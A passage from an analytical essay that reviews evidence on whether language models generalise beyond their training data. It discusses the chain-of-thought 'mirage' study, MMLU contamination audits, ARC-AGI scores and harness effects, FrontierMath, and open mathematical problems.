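Marcus thinks the Apple results confirm his long-standing view that neural networks break down outside their training distribution. In August 2025 he found further support in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, by Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues at Arizona State University. Zhao and colleagues call chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes a series of intermediate steps before its answer, "a brittle mirage" that disappears outside the training distribution. According to Marcus, they had shown this even for the latest models.

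For the study published that August, researchers trained their own small networks from scratch, so they controlled all the training data, which nobody outside a company can do for a commercial model. The networks learned to transform short strings of letters. One operation replaced each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so that LEMON became YRZBA. The other moved the last letter to the front, which gave NLEMO. The researchers trained the networks on some sequences of two operations, with the intermediate string written out each time, and then tested them on other sequences.

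The networks were perfect on familiar sequences of operations, but they almost never got the whole chain right when operations they had practised were combined in a new way. Networks trained on strings of four letters also failed on shorter and longer ones. A little further training on the new cases quickly improved performance. Zhao and colleagues see this as evidence that training extends the range of familiar patterns without creating a general ability to reason.

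The study's main network had four layers and vectors of only 32 numbers. The researchers repeated the test with networks of about 68,000 to 543 million parameters. The results show that writing out intermediate steps is not enough to make a network generalise, and that the written steps can look reasonable when the answer is wrong. They don't support Marcus's claim about the latest models, because even the largest network tested was smaller than the full version of GPT-2 from 2019, which had 1.5 billion parameters.

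The narrow training data may explain much of the failure. With only two operations, a network can learn each combination separately and still get a perfect score in training. Li and Webb's networks similarly needed diverse data to develop a general variable. Neither study shows what happens when the training text is as varied as a large model's. To test whether Zhao's result holds for large models, researchers would have to use operations the models haven't seen, and they can't assume that a puzzle on the web is new to the models.

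## How models do on problems that are new

Researchers need a good reason to think a problem is new to a model before they can use it to test how the model handles new problems. They usually can't search the model's training data, because most developers keep it private. So they keep their test questions secret, write them after the cutoff date of the model's training data, or choose problems that nobody has solved. They can also check whether a model seems to remember a published test, and for a few models they can trace an answer to the training documents that influenced it.

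A question can be secret or recent and still resemble older ones. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a computer game released after the model's training cutoff. But the game is a sequel, so the model had probably read a lot about its predecessor. How new a problem is to a model depends on how much it differs from everything in the training data, which is hard to measure.

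### Looking for remembered questions

Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tested whether six models had memorised MMLU, a popular set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They also searched the web for 513 of the questions. For 13.8% of these, the results contained the correct answer word for word and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. The real share online is probably higher, because they read only short extracts from the top five results and would have missed paraphrases.

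They also had GPT-4o rewrite 100 questions so that each described its subject indirectly instead of naming it. The models' average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 54.5%, and in law and ethics it fell by about 20 percentage points. The models may have partly recognised the original wording, or the indirect descriptions may have made the questions harder. We can't separate these explanations without human scores on both versions.

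In a third test, the models had to fill in a missing word in a question or reconstruct a hidden wrong answer. Reddy M and Karmakar report signs of memorisation for 72.5% of the questions. That figure is hard to accept, because one correctly guessed word was enough to flag a question, and language models can often guess a missing word in a sentence they have never seen. Reproducing a wrong answer word for word is better evidence, and the models did that 14.2% of the time. The results for DeepSeek-R1 suggest a fault in the testing, because it got only 29% of the original questions right, compared with 25% for guessing among four options, and never supplied a missing word.

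The audit's estimate of how much contamination raises scores is a calculation, not a measurement. Reddy M and Karmakar multiplied the reported accuracy by the share of flagged questions and by a factor of 0.4 from earlier work:

0.74 × 0.138 × 0.4 ≈ 0.04

A gain of four percentage points from contamination is a good reason to ignore small differences between models on MMLU, but it would not explain about 70 of the 74 points.

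### Tracing answers to training documents

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Laura Ruis and colleagues directly examined the training data of two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They used influence functions, which estimate how much the probability of an answer would change if a particular document had counted slightly more in training. They ranked five million documents by this estimate for 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones.

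The most influential documents often contained the answers to the factual questions, and different questions depended on different documents. For the mathematical questions, such as finding the slope of a line through two points, the answer rarely appeared in the most influential documents. The same documents tended to influence all mathematical questions of one type, even when the numbers differed, and many of them showed how to solve such problems with a formula or computer code.

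So the models seem to have learned methods from their training text and applied them to other numbers. This evidence is limited, because influence functions are only approximate. Five million documents are also a small part of such a model's training data, so a stored answer could have been elsewhere in it. A critic could also say that a method is itself a pattern in the training data, but on that reading step 4 no longer conflicts with generalisation, because a system that applies a method to new numbers is generalising.

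### An ARC-AGI puzzle

The mathematical questions in that study were new cases of a familiar kind. The AI researcher François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019 to test whether a system can work out an unfamiliar rule. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change. The solver has to find the rule behind the change and apply it to another grid. The puzzle below is invented and has a single row, whereas real grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns.

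| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | red, red, blank, blank, grey | blank, blank, red, red, grey |
| Example 2 | blue, blank, blank, blank, grey | blank, blank, blank, blue, grey |
| Example 3 | red, blue, blank, blank, grey | blank, blank, red, blue, grey |
| Test | blue, red, blank, blank, blank, grey | ? |

Example 1 fits at least three rules. The coloured cells might move two places to the right, the cells to the left of grey might reverse order, or the coloured cells might slide right until they reach grey. In Example 2 the blue cell moves three places, so the first rule is wrong. In Example 3 a reversal would put blue before red, so the second is wrong too. Sliding fits all three examples, so the answer to the test is "blank, blank, blank, blue, red, grey".

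*ARC-AGI-2* (2025) stresses that every puzzle is unique and that nobody needs language or facts about the world to solve one. The puzzles assume only basic ideas such as counting, symmetry and the persistence of objects. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, keeps some puzzles private for official scoring. The second set, ARC-AGI-2, came out in March 2025. It has the same format as the original set but harder rules, often several at once. People spend an average of about 30 seconds on a puzzle from the original set and about 300 seconds on one from ARC-AGI-2.

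### From 3% to over 90%

Language models made little progress on the original puzzles for years, even as developers made them much larger. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, says that this changed in late 2024 with OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3. On ARC-AGI-2, the best score was still 3.0% in May 2025. By July 2026 ARC Prize had measured 92.5%, and in September OpenAI reported 95.0% for its GPT-6 Astra.

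Smaller systems also improved by adapting to each puzzle separately. A team from Nvidia won ARC Prize's 2025 contest with a score of 24% on the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. The team used a model with only 4 billion parameters, trained it on artificial puzzles and adjusted its weights again during the test. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) call the year's defining theme the refinement loop, in which a system writes a program for one puzzle and repeatedly improves it using feedback.

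These scores contradict Ishita, who wrote in March 2026 that performance on ARC-AGI "has notably plateaued" and cited work by Chollet from 2024. That fairly described models before o1, but it was out of date when she published it. She attributed the supposed plateau to a lack of grounding. But the models that now solve the puzzles have no more at stake in their environment than the earlier ones had, so a lack of grounding wasn't what held the earlier models back.

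Ishita can answer that a high score doesn't prove the ability. She warns that engineers may produce systems that pass a test without having the ability it is meant to measure. She calls these systems "gerrymandered", a term from the philosopher Henry Shevlin. This is a reasonable worry about any famous test, but it changes the argument. Ishita used low scores as evidence that the models lacked something, so she can't dismiss high scores without showing how the models got them.

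### What practice on similar puzzles can explain

*ARC-AGI-3* suggests how they might have got them. A developer can ask a model to invent puzzles like the public ones and solve them, check the solutions with a program, and train the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones. Repeating this can produce millions of puzzles. If they cover the possible rules densely enough, any secret puzzle will be close to one the model has practised, so the model will hardly need to adapt. ARC Prize believes this has happened with both older sets, whether or not developers intended it.

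Its evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received the puzzles as grids of digits, and the prompt did not mention ARC-AGI or colours. Yet the model's reasoning included the phrases "Target is Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which match ARC-AGI's colour code. The code is arbitrary, so the model could hardly have guessed it and must have been trained on ARC-AGI material.

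That is good evidence that the model had learned the format. It doesn't show how much the model was trained on such puzzles or how much that training helped, since the model could have learned the colour code from web pages about the public puzzles. Training on other puzzles also can't supply the answer to a secret one. A model trained on thousands of puzzles with sliding blocks still has to infer that the blocks in this puzzle slide rather than reverse.

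If ARC Prize is right, high scores on ARC-AGI-2 show success at new cases of familiar kinds of problem, and perhaps at new combinations of familiar rules, but not at new kinds of problem. The same doubt arose about Lake and Baroni's network, which practised on many small languages. This doubt is a serious objection to treating the scores as a measure of general intelligence, but it doesn't support the claim that models only retrieve stored answers.

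### Games without instructions

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, partly to make this kind of preparation harder. It consists of 135 simple computer games, each with several levels, on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The player isn't told the rules or the goal and has to work them out by pressing keys or clicking on cells and seeing what happens. ARC Prize published only 25 of the games and deliberately made the other 110 harder and different from those.

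The designers also had a test for whether two games were different enough. Suppose programs of lengths L₁ and L₂ solve the two games separately, and a program of length L₁₂ solves both. The games are probably too similar if

L₁₂ ≤ ½ (L₁ + L₂)

For example, if two games each need a program of 200 lines and a single program of 200 lines solves both, they have essentially the same rules. Checking for this reduces overlap between the benchmark's own games, but it can't show how much they overlap with games that a developer has generated for training.

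The score measures how efficiently a player learns. If people typically complete a level in h actions and the model takes a, the model's score for that level is

S = (h / a)²

up to a limit slightly above 100%. A model that needs 20 actions where people need 10 gets 25%, and one that needs 100 would get 1%, although in practice ARC Prize stops a run at five times the human number. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the total and the last is worth a third, so a model that completed only the first level of every game, as efficiently as people do, would score just under 7%.

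| Result | Model | Score on the private games |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026, as rescored in April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| By July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

ARC Prize measured all of these scores with its standard set-up. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gave the best score at release as 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. At the time, ARC Prize compared models with the second-best of ten human players on each game. The April version uses the middle-ranking player, which is a less demanding standard, but the effect on scores is tiny compared with the rise that followed. GPT-6 Astra is no longer the newest model. In *AI #197*, thezvi describes GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest at the frontier, more intelligent but a step back in many kinds of usefulness.

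People do less well on these games than ARC Prize's headline suggests. ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but it counts a game as solvable if at least two of the ten people who tried it completed it, so a game can pass even when most of them gave up. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, writes that people reliably score over 90%, but OpenAI, which has an interest in a low human figure, estimates from the published logs that the average tester scored 48% on the 25 public games.

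### What a model may remember between moves

GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% on the same private games. The scores differ because of the harness, the software that shows the model each position, passes on its moves and controls what information carries over between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for two harnesses. The standard harness keeps only the notes that the model writes in its replies and discards the model's private reasoning after every move. The other, the Provider Adapter, keeps the private reasoning and replaces old parts of a long conversation with a summary.

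| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort on the adapter than with maximum effort on the standard harness. Astra therefore probably failed on the standard harness more because it lost track of what it had learned than because it couldn't discover the rules. People playing these games remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so in that respect the adapter gives the fairer comparison with people.

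The standard harness gives the fairer comparison between models, because the other models' scores come from it. TNW admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9%, from a different harness, with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, from the standard one. OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% by preserving its reasoning and summarising old context. In July, The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared that result with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but OpenAI had used the public games, which are easier than the private ones used to score Opus 5.

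A harness can also contain the solution. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, researchers at Duke University wrote one with a few public games in mind. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game from 0% to 97.1%, but on another game the model still scored 0%. The harness relied mostly on the researchers' own intelligence. The Decoder reported that Chollet, responding to OpenAI's results, ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but accepted general settings that every customer can use. The Provider Adapter meets this standard because it helps a model remember what it has found out about a game but contains no information about how the game works.

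### Did the models practise on similar games?

Developers could have prepared for ARC-AGI-3 once its format was public. ARC Prize attributed Claude Opus 5's jump on the benchmark to better logical reasoning, and noted that the model had turned games into algebra and formulated its own equations for reflections. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports this explanation, but adds that Anthropic could have trained the model on similar games, with rewards for exploring and discovering rules, although there is no proof that it did.

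Results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, fit the second reading better. Opus 5 scored 43.4, about the same as Kimi K3 and Fable 5, and its lead over the earlier Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. A model that names the rules before it has any evidence is recognising a type of game. That often works, but if the game is of another type, the model can stop looking for the actual rules too early.

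For Astra the evidence points the other way, though there is less of it. On the Provider Adapter it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and about half as many on average. Familiarity with such games could help explain this, as it would for a person who plays a lot of puzzle games. But Astra also solved nearly all of the private games, whose mechanics differ from those of the public ones. Practice alone could explain that only if OpenAI's training covered almost every mechanic ARC Prize's designers thought of. This is possible because the games are small and all use the same few ideas about objects and space. Testing Astra on a set like Witness would help settle this.

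ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence. It says that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and aren't open-ended like the real world.

### Mathematics without a known answer

Research problems avoid some of these doubts, because a model can't have memorised an answer that nobody has published. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of unpublished, research-level maths problems whose answers a computer can check. The best model scored about 5% when the set appeared in July 2025, and OpenAI reports 98% for GPT-6 Astra. The two scores come from different versions of the test, because Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs it, issued a corrected version in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The errors may have lowered the early scores, but a model that failed only on the faulty problems would have scored far more than 5%.

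Somebody had to solve each FrontierMath problem to write it, so methods for solving it exist even if the answer is unpublished. OpenAI commissioned the original problems and has had access to many of them, so the test is less well hidden from its models than from competitors' models.

Open problems are much harder. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, many still unsolved. Epoch AI gave models 68 of the unsolved ones, with a fixed budget for each attempt, and GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%, compared with 98% on FrontierMath. The low rate doesn't show that the model was retrieving answers on FrontierMath, since most professional mathematicians would solve none of the 68. If the two solutions are new, they are better evidence against step 4 than the 98%. This needs checking, because in October 2025 people at OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved several Erdős problems, but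 it had only found published solutions that the person who maintains the list didn't know about.

OpenAI also says that GPT-5.6 Sol has solved the cycle double cover conjecture, which mathematicians had tried to prove for decades. The conjecture is that if removing any one line from a network of points joined by lines never cuts the network in two, then the network has a collection of loops that together use each line exactly twice.

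On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Such a check rules out mistakes in the reasoning, though somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim. OpenAI warns that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. Mathematicians will need much longer than a few days to judge how many of the manuscripts are correct, new and interesting. We also can't calculate a success rate without knowing how many problems the model attempted.

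A new proof may combine known methods, as most human proofs do, rather than use a new kind of mathematics. In the grades of generalisation, such a proof counts as a new combination, although one that experts had failed to find. Because the proof is new, the model can't have copied the combination from a text that already contained it, since that text would have contained the proof.

### Research without an answer key

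*ARC-AGI-3* argues that models have advanced so quickly in mathematics and programming because reasoning models can automate work in a field if they know enough about it and their answers can be checked exactly. Both conditions hold in mathematics, where models can learn from millions of attempts because a program can check which ones succeeded. The paper infers that a model's ability to reason depends on its knowledge of the subject, and says that human reasoning is not tied to knowledge in this way. That contrast seems too sharp, because people, such as chess players, also reason much better about subjects they know. The point about checks is stronger, and it implies that models will do worse in fields where nobody can write an exact check.

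A small study supports the prediction. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two papers that had not yet appeared. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote those papers judged the results and rejected both. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions ended in much the same way.

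The agents handled the engineering but fell short on the research as a whole. A program that doesn't work fails visibly, but there is no such check on deciding which experiment would answer the question or whether to believe the result. The failure is hard to blame on a lack of grounding in Ishita's sense, since the same agents dealt competently with computers that gave them errors and results. A shortage of training signals for good judgement is a simpler explanation, although two papers are too few to establish it. The judges may also have been hard to please, because they had already answered the same questions in their own way.

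### Practice, computation and tools

The grade of generalisation that a result supports depends on what the model had practised, which outsiders seldom know. The private games of ARC-AGI-3 are the best evidence so far for success at new kinds of problem, because a player has to discover both the rules and the goal. If Astra had practised on a wide range of similar games, its score would instead show that it can recombine familiar mechanics. The games provide little evidence about longer inputs, because a game of a few levels doesn't require thousands of exact steps. A model that plays one perfectly might still lose track of its moves in a very large Tower of Hanoi.

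A model that needs few actions may still need a lot of computation. Astra needed fewer moves than people to learn a game, so it learned from less experience. But its best run on the standard harness cost $26,098 for 55 games, or about $475 a game, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 a game before bonuses. ARC Prize doesn't count thinking as an action, so a model can consider many hypotheses before it moves. Such a search is a legitimate way to solve a problem, and mathematicians do it too, but a high score may depend on more computation than most users would pay for.

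ARC Prize gave Astra no code interpreter in its two main tests, although ARC Prize can't see whether a company's model uses tools behind the interface. Astra wrote its own symbols instead. Its notes on one game include "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a plan to move parts that it had named after their colour numbers. Nobody had taught Astra this notation for the game, and it had to keep each term's meaning constant for the plan to work. Inventing such conventions is one of the abilities that Santoro and colleagues proposed to look for in machines.

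In a separate test with a harness called PRO-LONG, Astra could also write and run programs. For a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another to predict the guards' patrols. It used a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened in the game. Marcus would count this combination of model and programs as a hybrid, but Astra had to discover the rules by playing and correct its programs when a prediction failed.
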